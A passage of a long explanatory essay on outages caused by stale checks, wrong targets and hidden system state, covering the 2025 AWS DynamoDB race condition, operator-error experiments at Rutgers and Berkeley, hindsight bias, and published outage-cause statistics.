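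DynamoDB was down for less than three hours, but the disruption at AWS lasted about 14 and a half. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, relies on DynamoDB to keep track of the physical machines underneath. During the outage, EC2 lost its records of many of these machines, and it then had so many to re-register that the attempts timed out. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and new servers did not launch normally until 10:36 a.m. Meanwhile, load balancer health checks failed because some new servers were still waiting for their network settings, so AWS's software took working capacity out of service. AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, much as it slowed its removal tool after the S3 outage. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours and that Amazon's video and music streaming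 also failed.

### When a correct check goes out of date

When Enactor A checked, Plan 110 was newer than the last plan applied, but by the time A applied it, other Enactors had installed many newer plans. This is a stale check, one whose result was true when the check ran but no longer true when the action took effect.

Let *C*(*s*) be the condition that makes an action safe in system state *s*. Suppose a program checks the condition at time *t* and its action takes effect after a delay *d*. The check is stale if

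*C*(*s*ₜ) is true, but *C*(*s*ₜ₊𝒹) is false.

MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this a time-of-check time-of-use race condition. A race condition is a fault that makes the result depend on the order in which two or more programs happen to act.

Enactor B's cleanup correctly identified plan 110 as very old, but it apparently treated old plans as unused. AWS doesn't mention any check of whether the plan was in use. This rule was normally reasonable, because each Enactor's check kept old plans from replacing new ones, but it was no longer safe once A's check was out of date.

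A shorter delay between a check and the action that relies on it makes the check less likely to be out of date. If changes that would make the check false happen at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance of at least one during a delay of *d* minutes is 1 − e^(−*d*/10).

| Delay between check and action | Chance that the check is stale (invented rate of change) |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.17% |
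| 1 minute | 9.5% |
| 10 minutes | 63% |

An engineer who acts within a second of checking will rarely have a problem, but a program that does the same thing 1,000 times a day will act on a stale check once or twice a day, on average. MITRE warns that shortening the delay doesn't fix the fault, and that a check can give a false sense of security. Its most basic advice is to leave out the check. That makes some sense in computer security, where an attacker can time a change to fall between the check and the action. For accidents, an imperfect check is usually much better than none, as long as nobody treats it as a guarantee.

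Looking before acting would probably have been enough at Cloudflare, but not at AWS. Cloudflare's production Gateway was going to keep using the old credentials until somebody changed them, so an engineer who checked at 20:30 could have relied on the result at 20:37. GitLab's engineer, too, could have relied on the server's name for as long as the terminal window stayed connected to that server. At AWS, several programs were constantly changing the fact that mattered, so even an accurate check was useful only briefly. A person, script or AI agent that has just checked something therefore needs to know who else can change it, and how soon.

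### Making the check part of the action

One partial remedy is to check again just before acting. If B's cleanup had checked the main endpoint immediately before deleting plan 110, it would probably have found the plan in use. But A could still have applied the plan between that check and the deletion.

To close the gap, the check and the action have to form one indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation. No other program can change the relevant state in the middle of it. For the Enactors, the two operations could look like this:

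```
apply(plan, endpoint):
    take the endpoint's lock
    if plan is newer than endpoint's current plan:
        point endpoint to plan
    release the lock

clean_up(plan, endpoint):
    take the endpoint's lock
    if endpoint is not using plan:
        delete plan's records for endpoint
    release the lock
```

In the October sequence, the first operation would have stopped A from replacing plan 145. If AWS had added only the second, A would have put plan 110 into use, but B would not have deleted it. DynamoDB would then have used an outdated list of load balancers until an Enactor applied the next plan, but that is far better than having no addresses. Both operations must use the same lock and, as MITRE advises, acquire it before they check. Otherwise, the state can change while they wait for the lock.

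AWS already had an indivisible check that an Enactor held the lock, but not that its plan was still newer. An Enactor sent its changes to Route 53 in a batch that would either succeed completely or change nothing. The batch began by deleting and recreating the lock record, which failed if another Enactor had taken over the lock. A still held the lock when it applied plan 110, but its check that the plan was newer had happened much earlier, outside the batch.

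*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a related problem in which a program's lock expires while the program is paused, and the program still writes its data when it resumes. One solution, which Hazelcast describes in the manual for its locking software, is to give each new holder of the lock a higher number. The service that stores the data records the highest number it has received and rejects any write with a lower one. Route 53 could in principle have rejected plan 110 in the same way after accepting plan 145. But a simple version of this check would also block deliberate rollbacks, so AWS would have to reissue the older plan under a new number.

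The check also has to test the right condition. On 16 September 2025, a month before the outage, AWS introduced a way to check and delete a file in S3 with one request (*Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets*, 2025). The request includes a short code that identifies the file's contents. If the contents have changed since the program last checked, the code no longer matches and S3 rejects the request (AWS, *How to perform conditional deletes*). This helps prevent a program from deleting somebody else's new work. It would not have prevented the deletion of plan 110, because the plan's contents had presumably stayed the same while its role changed from unused to active.

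A similar condition might have worked for Cloudflare's credentials. The storage system could block the deletion of any credentials that production had used in the past few minutes. In March, this would have stopped the deletion without anyone having to suspect a mistake in the earlier commands. Cloudflare would need a way to override the rule when a thief was using the credentials.

### Why AWS's tests missed the fault

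Tests seldom catch a fault that depends on a rare order of events. Howard said a test might run a million times without producing that order. Engineers can instead build a simplified model of the system and have a program called a model checker explore every possible order of steps.

In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) modeled the race with one Planner and two Enactors, based on AWS's public report and some assumptions about the system's design. The Enactors were never supposed to delete the active plan, but the model checker found a sequence in which they did. The slower Enactor applied plan 3 after the faster one had applied plan 4, and the faster one's cleanup then deleted plan 3, which was now active. This no longer happened when Younas made the critical statements indivisible.

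Demirbas (2025) began *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* with a version of this model in which an Enactor did all its work in one step, so no race could occur. The fault appeared after Demirbas split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. The split lets other Enactors keep working while one waits for a slow update. Indivisible steps are easy to model but can slow down a real system, so designers usually try to keep them short.

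AWS had no such model of its DNS system before the outage. It built one afterwards and found that the original design was correct. Later changes to the code had introduced the fault, so a model made at the design stage would not have revealed it. Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog about software failures, adds that the outage involved five features meant to improve reliability: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the cleanup, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record.

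A model protects a system only while the code matches it. AWS used its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare the new model with the code that was running that night. Some of the differences it found were harmless simplifications in the model, but others led the engineers to the fault. They had already switched off the DNS automation in every region, since the same sequence could have happened in any of them. They had a tested fix by 22 October and had installed it worldwide by 28 October.

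## Experiments that watched operators make mistakes

Postmortems alone can't show how often an operation goes wrong. Cloudflare and AWS investigated their 2025 failures because customers had lost service, but engineers replace credentials and clear out old files every day without writing a postmortem. Some of them probably pick the wrong machine and do no harm. In an experiment, researchers can watch every attempt and count the successes and harmless mistakes too.

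### Running an auction site

Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues built an auction site at Rutgers University, modelled on eBay, and asked volunteers to look after it (*Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*, 2004). Two web servers running Apache received customers' requests, five application servers running Tomcat worked out the replies, and another machine held the database. Software that imitated customers sent the site about 200 requests a second.

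The 21 volunteers were 14 graduate students, two of the department's computing staff and five professional programmers. The researchers classed 11 of them as novices, five as intermediates and five as experts. Every volunteer received an explanation of the system, a diagram and written instructions, and could watch a live graph of how many requests the site was handling. The researchers recorded every command.

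In 27 of the 43 runs, the operator did planned maintenance: adding an application server, moving the database to a faster machine or upgrading a web server. In the other 16, the operator had to find and repair a fault that the researchers had planted.

The operators made 42 mistakes, or about one per run. Of these, 24 were configuration mistakes and 14 were incorrect restarts. Nineteen of the 42 reduced the site's throughput. The researchers could later reproduce 40 of the mistakes, and 11 of those did no immediate harm. At a real company, nobody would have written a postmortem about those 11 unless a later event had triggered them.

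Experts also made mistakes in a large fraction of their runs, partly because they did most of the hardest tasks. Four experts looked for a failing disk in the database machine. One found it in 34 minutes, and the other three had not found it after an average of two hours. Two of those three saw error messages about the disk in a log but ignored them.

### Mistakes that depended on the target or the state

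Nagaraja and colleagues sorted the mistakes by what the operator did and what effect it had. They didn't separate out the mistakes that depended on the target or the system's state, but their descriptions are detailed enough to identify the clearest cases.

| Mistake | Times | What made it a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Starting Apache from the wrong one of two installed copies | 4 | The other copy was the one to start |
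| Shutting down both web servers at once | 5 | Stopping one is safe only while the other is running |
| Installing the database on the slower of two disks | 1 | The other disk was the right target |
| Write-protecting the database's files | 1 | The database would fail at its next restart |

These make up 11 of the 42 mistakes. We can infer little about real outages from this proportion, because the researchers chose the tasks and happened to leave two copies of Apache on the web servers.

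One of the operators who started the wrong copy of Apache had just edited the other copy's settings. Another took the whole site down by starting the wrong copy and needed ten minutes to find and fix the problem.

The five operators who stopped both web servers had reason to restart each one, since a restart would make it load a new list of application servers. The first shutdown was harmless but left only one web server running, much as GitLab's first deletion left its primary without a copy. The second shutdown made the site unavailable. But the operators had stopped the first server themselves, so the fact that it was down was hardly hidden from them.

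The task was meant to make the database faster, but one operator chose the slow disk, which left the database slower than it should have been. The operator never noticed because it still worked.

The write-protected files are the clearest example of a latent fault. An operator checking the database's files during a repair accidentally made the whole directory read-only. The database had already opened its files, so it kept writing to them. It would have failed only when somebody restarted it, and that person would have had little reason to suspect a command from an earlier repair.

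A looser grouping would include three operators, two of them experts, who upgraded Apache but left the new version reading its web pages from the old version's folder. Anyone who later deleted the old version would have deleted the live site's pages. That would have been a hidden-state error, since deleting an old version of a program is usually safe.

### Testing a change before customers meet it

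Nagaraja and colleagues proposed a remedy that they called validation. It works as follows:

1. The operator moves the component that needs work into an isolated part of the live system, where it can't affect customers.
2. The operator makes the change.
3. Validation software sends the component a stream of realistic requests. These are either recordings or copies of the requests that a similar working component is receiving at that moment.
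4. The software compares the component's replies with those of the working one.
5. If they match, the operator returns the component to service without changing its settings.

Many companies instead test changes on a staging system. The operator then has to repeat some of the configuration on the live machines and can get it wrong there. The researchers estimated that testing on staging would have caught 17 of the 42 mistakes.

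To test validation, the researchers replayed the commands behind the 40 reproducible mistakes, and validation caught 26. They judged that it would also have caught the two that could not be reproduced, for a total of 28 of 42, or two-thirds. It caught 22 of the 29 mistakes with an immediate effect but only 4 of the 11 dormant ones. In each of those four, a web server lacked a correct entry for a new application server, and validation caught the mistake only when it tested the two machines together. It therefore missed the write-protected database.

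Seven graduate students then used validation in eight live runs. They made nine mistakes, and validation caught six. One student started an upgraded web server with its default settings, and validation kept it from serving customers. But the student gave up after trying to configure the server for 35 minutes, because the failed test didn't show what was wrong.

Comparing replies also doesn't work when the change is supposed to alter them. Oliveira, Nagaraja and colleagues (2006), in *Understanding and Validating Database System Administration*, extended the method to databases and added a version that compares the result with a description of what the change should produce, so it doesn't need a correct example. The extended system detected 19 of 23 mistakes the researchers inserted on purpose.

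#### Actions that nobody needed to take

In the original experiment, validation missed 14 mistakes, including unnecessary restarts and hardware replacements. One novice restarted the database while looking for a fault in the application servers. The site had only one database, so it could not answer most requests until the restart finished.

Validation tests whether the system behaves correctly after an action. An unnecessary database restart passes this test because the database works as well as it did before. The harm occurs during the restart, and the error is in the diagnosis that led the operator to act. To catch that error, somebody would have to check the system's state before the restart to see whether it was needed. GitLab's second deletion was also unnecessary, and it would have passed such a test if the engineer had run the deletion on the intended server.

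Validation also depends on the operator working on the component in the isolated area. If they type the command into a window open on a live machine instead, it can affect customers without being tested first.

### Blocking commands until the tests pass

The Rutgers group's later system, Barricade, dealt with that gap by controlling which commands operators could run and where. Bianchini, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Barricade*, a set of slides about the system, explain that it monitors an operator's commands and estimates which task is under way. It then calculates the expected cost of a mistake:

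expected cost = P(task) × P(mistake | task) × cost of a mistake in that task

The first term is the probability that the operator is doing the task, and the second is the probability of a mistake if they are. When the result exceeds a threshold, Barricade takes the machines the operator is working on out of service. It also blocks risky actions, such as starting and stopping server programs or editing their configuration files. It runs tests in the background and, once they pass, lets the operator apply the change to the remaining machines one at a time. A senior operator can override the blocks.

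Barricade should prevent an operator from shutting down both web servers at once, which validation could not do. But its formula gives each task a single cost, so emptying a database directory would have the same expected cost with or without a working backup, unless the engineers who set up Barricade had defined the two cases as separate tasks.

Oliveira, Tjang and colleagues (2010) tested their system, Barricade, with 20 volunteers. It detected and contained 39 of the 43 mistakes the volunteers made in 49 runs on an internet service. The slides give a total of 75 out of 82 mistakes in 64 runs, including runs on a second system that imitated a university department's email and login servers. Barricade's 91% on the internet service is much higher than validation's two-thirds, but the gap may partly reflect differences between the experiments, since different people made different mistakes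 and the earlier figure came mainly from replayed commands.

### Replacing a failed disk

In *Towards Availability and Maintainability Benchmarks*, Brown (2001) of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a much narrower task, replacing a failed disk in a RAID-5 system. RAID-5 spreads data over several disks so that the data survives the failure of any one of them. If somebody chooses the wrong target and removes a healthy disk before the system has rebuilt the missing data, everything may be lost.

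The five participants were a trained system administrator, three graduate students and a professor, all from Brown's research group. They were given printed step-by-step instructions, which they could keep and write on, and as much time as they wanted to study them and try out the system. They then spent up to 45 minutes on each of three operating systems while software made simulated disks fail at random. They had to notice each failure, wait for the system to rebuild the data on a spare disk (on Windows they had to start the rebuild themselves), remove the failed disk and put a new one into use. If they tried to remove a healthy disk, the software blocked the removal and logged the attempt.

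| | Windows 2000 | Solaris 7 | Red Hat Linux 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs attempted | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| Errors of all kinds | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Errors that would have lost data | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Data-loss rate | 2.9% | 0% | 9.7% |

The participants would therefore have lost data in about 4% of 99 repairs, on a routine task with the instructions in front of them.

Much of the trouble came from the disks' names. Windows numbered the disks from 1 on the screen, but the physical disks were numbered from 0, so disk 3 on the screen was physical disk 2. On their first Windows repair, one participant read the number off the screen and removed the wrong disk. The instructions explained how to display the physical number with a couple of clicks, but this participant didn't know that the two numbers could differ. Another participant, who did know, kept double-checking and complained that "it was too easy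 to replace the wrong disk".

Linux identified disks by letter in its commands and by number in its status report. In the training slides' example, the report's numbers match the physical ones at first. When the spare takes over from a failed disk, it also takes that disk's number, so the numbers no longer match. A participant who had learned to trust the numbers could therefore remove the right disk the first time and a healthy one later. One participant did remove a healthy disk after relying on those numbers. Solaris put the physical number in each disk's name, and nobody using it made an error that destroyed data.

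Other errors came from repetition. One participant reused earlier commands to save typing and sometimes forgot to change the disk's name from the previous repair. Another participant twice forgot to replace the failed disk on Linux, where the repair took many separate commands and nothing on the screen showed which came next. Practice helped on Windows, where all the errors came in the first two repairs, but on Linux a participant made an error that destroyed data as late as the sixth repair.

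The participant who wrote scripts for the Linux repair made no errors on that system. Writing the scripts took the first few repairs, and the same participant's Solaris scripts had bugs at first. Someone also still had to type in which disk had failed.

Brown warned that the experiment was too small for firm statistical conclusions about repair times, and the data-loss rates are even less reliable. If participants were as likely to lose data on Solaris as on Windows, there would be a 38% chance of seeing no data loss in 33 repairs. At the Linux rate, the chance would be about 3.5%, which looks like better evidence of a real difference, but this calculation treats every repair as independent, when only four people used Solaris and a couple of participants account for the Linux errors. The explanation in terms of names is more convincing than the percentages, because the participants described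 the same confusion in their own words.

### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Neither experiment gives a usable error rate for professional operators today. *Human-Aware Computer System Design* (Bianchini, Martin and colleagues) lists the limits of the Rutgers study. Most of the volunteers were students with little experience, and they had only the throughput graph, while professionals have many monitoring tools. Both limits probably made mistakes more common. But the tasks were fairly simple, and the volunteers didn't have to work through the night on a broken site with customers waiting, which probably made mistakes rarer. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

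The software has also changed. The volunteers edited configuration files by hand and typed most of their commands, whereas Atlassian and Cloudflare used scripts and deployment tools. A script prevents operators from forgetting steps, as Brown's participants did, but it doesn't prevent a wrong identifier like the one at Atlassian.

The kinds of mistake are more likely to carry over than the rates. Systems still commonly have two copies of a program, two servers that must not stop together, and names that don't match the things they refer to. Experienced people also report similar errors. Oliveira and colleagues surveyed 51 database administrators, all with at least two years' experience and 20 with more than ten. The causes they gave for their problems included accidentally copying changes from the test database to the live one. Of those surveyed, 84% tested changes in an environment that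 differed from the live system, so a change could pass the test and still fail in production. These are the recollections of people who chose to answer an online survey, and the survey didn't count how many attempts went well.

The Rutgers researchers had automated only part of the set-up for each experiment, and Bianchini and colleagues admit that on several occasions they caught their own mistakes in the manual part just before a volunteer was due to start.

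## What the six cases share and where they differ

In all six outages, a person or a program acted on an assumption that was false by the time the action took effect. Investigators of a real outage have to reconstruct both the system's state and what the operator believed it was, whereas researchers in a laboratory know the state while the operator is working.

| Case | Assumption | Actual state | Where to find the true fact | Cheapest read-only check | Repair afterwards |
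|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, 2017 | This terminal is on the replica | It was on the primary | The server's name, probably in the prompt | Read the name | Clearer prompts, hourly snapshots, tested backups |
| Amazon S3, 2017 | The command removes a few servers | It removed many more and forced a restart lasting hours | Servers' roles: presumably AWS's records. Restart time: nowhere | List the selected servers and what they support. None for the restart time | Minimum-capacity check, slower removal, smaller partitions |
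| Knight, 2012 | All eight servers have the new code | One had the old code | The eighth server | Compare the versions on all eight | Outside review of deployment, order limits and incident response |
| Atlassian, 2022 | These identifiers refer to apps | They referred to whole sites | The records behind the deletion interface | Look up each identifier's type | Block on bulk site deletion, soft delete, staged deletion |
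| Cloudflare, March 2025 | Production uses the new credentials | It still used the old ones | Production's release history | Read that history | Logs of the credentials in use, a tool that requires the environment |
| DynamoDB, October 2025 | This plan is newer than the last one applied | True at the check, false at the update | The current DNS records | None that stays true for long enough | Fix for the race, extra protection against wrong plans |

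Knight's repairs are the least documented. The SEC considered changes the firm had already made but did not list them. The settlement required Knight to pay for the outside review.

### What a check could have done

At GitLab, Knight, Atlassian and Cloudflare, checking the right record once would have been enough to catch the problem, because the information was available and would not change before the operator acted. Some records were easier to check than others. GitLab's engineer probably had the server's name on the same line as the command, while Cloudflare's engineers had to open a release history. Knight's technician would have had to query a server they had no reason to single out. Atlassian would have needed a script, because 883 identifiers were too many to look up by hand.

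In the S3 outage, a list of the selected servers would have exposed the wrong input, but no record showed how long a full restart would take. AWS could have learned that only by restarting the subsystems at their current size, a test that carries its own risks, unlike a read-only check.

DynamoDB's software did check, but the result went out of date before it acted. Telling an operator to check before acting is therefore good advice for four of the cases and half of the S3 case, but it would have done little to prevent the DynamoDB outage.

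### What started each outage and what decided its size

Some of the facts in these cases are triggers, without which there would have been no outage, and others are magnifiers, which only made the outage larger or longer. GitLab separated the two in its own analysis. It asked "why?" five times about the site going down and eight times about the slow restoration, and the missing backups come up only in the second series. Jones made the same distinction at Cloudflare, where human error started the outage and poor visibility of the credentials in use prolonged it.

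Most of the lost time came from problems that slowed recovery. GitLab's engineer stopped the deletion within seconds, but slow disks kept the site down for about 18 hours. Atlassian's script ran for 23 minutes, but some customers waited 14 days to get their sites back because the company could not restore hundreds at once.

Shared dependencies spread an outage to other services. DynamoDB failed in one region, Northern Virginia, but AWS reports that some customers of Redshift, its data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups through a service in Northern Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers because a subsystem that holds account data was returning invalid responses. AWS had designed the site to bypass that subsystem if it failed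 to respond, but not if it returned invalid responses.

Other facts make an outage smaller. Cloudflare's cache kept about 65% of reads working while every write failed.

*How Complex Systems Fail*, by the physician Richard Cook, argues against singling out a trigger. It says that serious failures need several contributing faults, none sufficient alone, and that naming one "root cause" mostly satisfies a social need to blame something specific. This seems right about causes, since GitLab's engineer would not have been deleting anything if replication had kept working. But separating triggers from magnifiers still helps predict what a repair will achieve, even if the boundary is sometimes a matter of degree. Knight's lack of an automatic limit was a magnifier, yet a tight enough limit would have stopped the trading before the losses became large.

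Magnifiers also worsen a wider range of problems. GitLab's missing backups would have made a disk failure or a malicious deletion worse, so fixing the backups was worthwhile whatever went wrong next.

### The objection from hindsight

The table's fifth column is easy to fill in with hindsight. Before the outage, GitLab's engineer could have checked the server's name, the backups, the version of the backup program, the mail filter, the free disk space, the network, the log settings and many other things. The few checks that mattered became clear only after the outage.

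In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) reports that people who learned how an event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely, even when it was improbable or the report of it was false. They also changed their minds about which details were relevant. The second effect is the bigger problem here because it suggests that "db1" in a green prompt is far more noticeable to a reader of the postmortem than it was to the engineer.

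Attempts to replicate the experiments have since had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants in the relevant study. One of the failures, by Seda and colleagues in 2025, was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their plan in advance. But the objection would hold even if the bias turned out to be small, because an investigator with perfect judgement would still know which of the hundreds of facts to look at, and the operator didn't.

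Cook similarly argues that every action an operator takes is a gamble, but people notice the gamble only when it fails. GitLab's first deletion was also a gamble, and nobody would have criticised it if nothing else had happened that evening.

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, distinguishes available data from data a person could have observed while busy with other tasks. After an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning left. Dekker replies that such a list doesn't explain why the crew missed the turn. The fourth column of the table is the same kind of list.

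Dekker also argues that "human error" is a symptom that needs explaining, and that investigators who treat it as the cause stop too early. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, give an example from 1796, when the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed an assistant whose observations differed from his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later found systematic reasons for the imprecision. Cloudflare blamed human error, while Atlassian (2022) wrote that "people don't cause incidents". Both companies then changed their tools, so in these two cases the label seems to have mattered less than Dekker feared.

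Allspaw's essay on Kitchen Soap applies the objection to Knight. The SEC found that Knight's controls were not "reasonably designed", but Allspaw doubts that anyone could have applied that standard before the loss. By the same reasoning, the controls were adequate on 31 July, the day before the loss. Allspaw asks whether readers would think Knight more prudent if it had lost $1,000, and whether the SEC's paragraph about the 97 emails would read differently if there had been one email or 10,000. The right repair depends on what made the engineer confident that all eight servers had the new code, and statements about what staff should have done draw attention away from that question.

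"If only" sentences may also distort the choice of remedy. In *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim asked people to choose remedies for an accident. Many who first thought of an "if only" then chose a remedy aimed at human behaviour, even in a setting where such remedies otherwise had little appeal. Surfing Complexity's *The problem with counterfactuals* (2019) gives a typical example, that a team should have paid attention to its email alerts. A reader of the table could easily make the same mistake and conclude that GitLab needed more attentive engineers.

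### Judging a check in advance

Dekker does allow that asking what people could have done may help investigators find countermeasures, even though it doesn't explain people's behaviour. Investigators can judge a countermeasure without knowing which accident comes next, by what it costs, how often it raises a false alarm and how many kinds of error it catches.

Suppose a check costs *c* each time and raises a false alarm with probability *f*, at a cost of *w*. Error *i* occurs with probability *p*ᵢ and would cause a loss of *L*ᵢ, and the check catches it with probability *d*ᵢ. The check is worth running if

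Σ *p*ᵢ*d*ᵢ*L*ᵢ > *c* + *fw*.

Hindsight inflates *p*ᵢ for the error that has just happened. A simple safeguard is to leave that error out of the sum and see whether the check is still worthwhile.

#### Reading the server's name

Reading the machine's name before every destructive command takes about five seconds and causes almost no false alarms. It would catch restarts and changed settings on the wrong machine as well as deletions, so it has some value even without counting GitLab's error. Evidence from before 2017, including the NRC's study of nuclear plants and Brown's study of failed disks, also suggested that people confuse similar targets. Running 300 five-second checks would add 25 minutes to every command, so an engineer had to choose among them and had reason to rank this one near the top.

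The weak point is *d*, the chance that the engineer notices what the prompt shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team runs 2,000 destructive commands a year, runs one in 10,000 of them on the wrong machine, and loses 100 hours to each error. The check takes the team 2.8 hours a year. If it catches half the errors, it saves 10 hours. If people mostly see the name they expect and the check catches only a tenth of the errors, it saves two hours, which is less than it takes.

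A script would be more reliable, but it has to check the right condition. At GitLab, a script that allowed deletion only after confirming that the server was a replica would probably have blocked the intended deletion on db2 as well as the mistaken one on db1, because db2's directory was already empty and no database could run there to provide the confirmation. A script that blocked deletion only when it found a running primary would have allowed the deletion on db2 and stopped it on db1.

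#### Comparing code versions

Comparing the versions on Knight's eight servers would have taken a few minutes per deployment. A single comparison after the last stage of the installation would have raised very few false alarms. Daily comparisons would have raised false alarms during the installation, when the versions differed on purpose, and staff would have learned to ignore them.

This check catches a forgotten server, a script that fails silently and a rollback abandoned halfway, without anyone having to know about Power Peg. It would have been a sensible precaution in June 2012, before the loss, so the reply to the hindsight objection is most convincing here.

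The SEC's other suggestions would work less well. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 would have found the fault, but a general rule to retest unused code whenever engineers change something near it could take a lot of work. Allspaw doubts that any engineer could list all the active and inactive paths through their own application. Monitoring the emails would have helped only if harmless ones were rare.

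#### A safeguard that regulators named beforehand

The need for one of Knight's missing safeguards was clear without hindsight, because the SEC's November 2010 rule required brokers to block orders that would exceed preset capital limits. Knight's staff assessed the firm's controls before the rule took effect in July 2011 and concluded that the controls complied. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

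When a reader raised the rule in a comment on Allspaw's essay, Allspaw answered that the rule requires "appropriate" limits, and that ten trading firms would give ten different figures. But the exact figure would hardly have mattered, because at that morning's average pace even a $1 billion limit would have stopped the trading within seven minutes.

#### Where the reply is weaker

Outsiders seldom have all the figures needed to evaluate the inequality. AWS, for instance, gives no figures for how often its minimum-capacity check blocks legitimate work. False alarms can be harmful. During the DynamoDB outage, failed health checks removed working load balancer capacity at AWS. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but engineers did not switch off the automatic removals until 9:36 a.m.

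Cook worries more generally that remedies added after an accident complicate a system and create new latent faults, even though the same accident was already unlikely to recur. This is a reason against adding a check for every postmortem. It is a weaker objection to a check that catches many kinds of error, or one that replaces something riskier, as Cloudflare's release tool replaced commands typed by hand.

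None of this shows that an operator was careless, because a check can be well worth adding even when a competent person had no particular reason to make it that night.

### Four kinds of repair

The repairs in the six cases show operators the system's state, refuse dangerous requests, slow them down, or make them reversible. The table gives a judgement of what each repair would have done if it had been in place before the outage.

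| Case | Show the state | Refuse the request | Slow it down | Make it reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Helps if the engineer looks | Prevents it, with a test for a running primary | Helps if deletion starts after a short delay | Shortens it greatly |
| Amazon S3 | Helps if the tool lists the servers first | Prevents it | Helps if somebody notices in time | Helps little, since the restart was the slow part |
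| Knight | Prevents it | Limits the loss | Reduces the loss | Fails, since other firms owned the other side of each trade |
| Atlassian | Prevents it, with a dry run | Prevents it | Saves some sites | Shortens it greatly |
| Cloudflare | Prevents it | Prevents it, with a test for credentials in use | Doesn't help | Helps if staff restore the old credentials first |
| DynamoDB | Doesn't help | Prevents it, if the test is part of the update | Could make it worse | Helps little |

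Refusal is the only measure that would have made a large difference in all six cases. But each refusal depends on a different condition, which somebody has to choose in advance and keep up to date. Showing the state is easier to design, doesn't block legitimate work, and also helps after an outage has begun. Cloudflare took 58 minutes to find the cause of its outage, and a log of the credentials in use could have shortened that considerably.

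The benefit of slowing an operation depends on whether anyone can see the damage while it is still small. At a tenth of its speed, Atlassian's script would have deleted about four sites a minute. If the first complaint had still come after eight minutes and staff had still needed 67 minutes to trace it to the script, about 290 sites would have been deleted instead of 883. If the complaint had come only after 300 deletions, as it did at full speed, the total would have been about 560. At Cloudflare, the deletion of the old credentials took effect slowly, over about an hour, and the delay only made the cause harder to recognise. At DynamoDB, a delayed update contributed to the fault by giving the check time to go out of date.

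Making an operation reversible is the fix least open to the objection from hindsight, because nobody has to predict the specific error. If an operator renames a data directory instead of deleting it, the data can be recovered whether the mistake was the wrong server, the wrong directory or a wrong diagnosis. This protection lasts only as long as the old copy is kept, and the rollback mechanism can itself fail. In the DynamoDB outage, the step that saved each plan for a possible rollback stopped the next plan from restoring the addresses.

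## What share of outages are of this kind

No published study seems to report what share of outages begin with a wrong target, a wrong scope or an unseen system state. The large studies count operator errors, configuration faults or upgrades, and an outage of this kind can fall under any of those labels. It can also happen without an operator, as at DynamoDB.

### What the published categories count

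Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, searched the web month by month for outages at 32 popular internet services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's cloud. They found 597 unplanned outages that occurred between 2009 and 2015, and read 1,247 news articles and postmortems about them. They found no cause for 355 of the outages and labelled the rest with one or more of 13 causes, such as "upgrade", "power" or "human".

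The other 242 outages received 340 labels. Upgrades were the most common with 54, followed by networks with 52 and software bugs with 51. Human error received 14, which is 4% of the labels, the figure the paper gives, but about 6% of the 242 outages.

| What is counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 human-error labels | 340 labels | 4.1% |
| 14 outages with that label | 242 outages with a known cause | 5.8% |
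| 14 outages with that label | All 597 outages | 2.3% |
| 102 human, configuration and upgrade labels | 340 labels | 30% |
| 82 to 86 outages with at least one of those three labels | 242 outages with a known cause | 34% to 36% |

The last row corrects for outages with more than one label. Nine outages had both the human and configuration labels, seven had configuration and upgrade, and five had upgrade and human. Subtracting these 21 from 102 leaves 81, but this leaves out any outage with all three labels. There was at least one, at Microsoft's Azure in 2014, and there can't have been more than five.

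The 355 outages without a known cause could change the share more than any of these corrections. The share is 2.3% of all outages if none of them involved human error, and 62% if all of them did. The true share is surely far below 62%, but the data can't rule that figure out.

Neither 4% nor 30% is the share of outages with hidden stakes. The 4% is probably too low even as a measure of human error, because Gunawi and colleagues did not guess at causes that companies left unstated. When a company blamed "a configuration problem", they used only the configuration label, although an engineer may have chosen the bad setting. The human label also covers other kinds of error. In one case, recovery was slower because the on-call staff lacked sufficient training to handle a particular type of power failure.

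The 30% includes plenty of ordinary defects, such as new caching code that made tweets disappear, but some of its outages closely resemble the six cases. At Dropbox in 2014, a faulty upgrade script reinstalled live machines that held active data. Reinstalling an idle machine is harmless, so this was a wrong-target error, but Gunawi and colleagues discuss it under upgrades, as an example of errors moving from people into automation. In the Azure outage of 2014, an operator switched on a setting for one type of storage server, though the tests had covered a different type. An Azure storage outage in December 2012 happened because an operator had returned repaired machines to service without switching on their protection, so the system reformatted them.

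Outages with hidden stakes can also have labels outside the 30%. At one company, a seemingly helpful code change moved data closer to its owners and overloaded a data centre. Whether this outage counts depends on what the engineers knew about the data centre's spare capacity, which a cause label doesn't record.

A cause's share of outages can also differ from its share of downtime. Human error had the fifth-longest median downtime of the 14 groups, counting outages of unknown cause as a group. That median is based on at most 14 outages, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

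### Older studies and the latest survey

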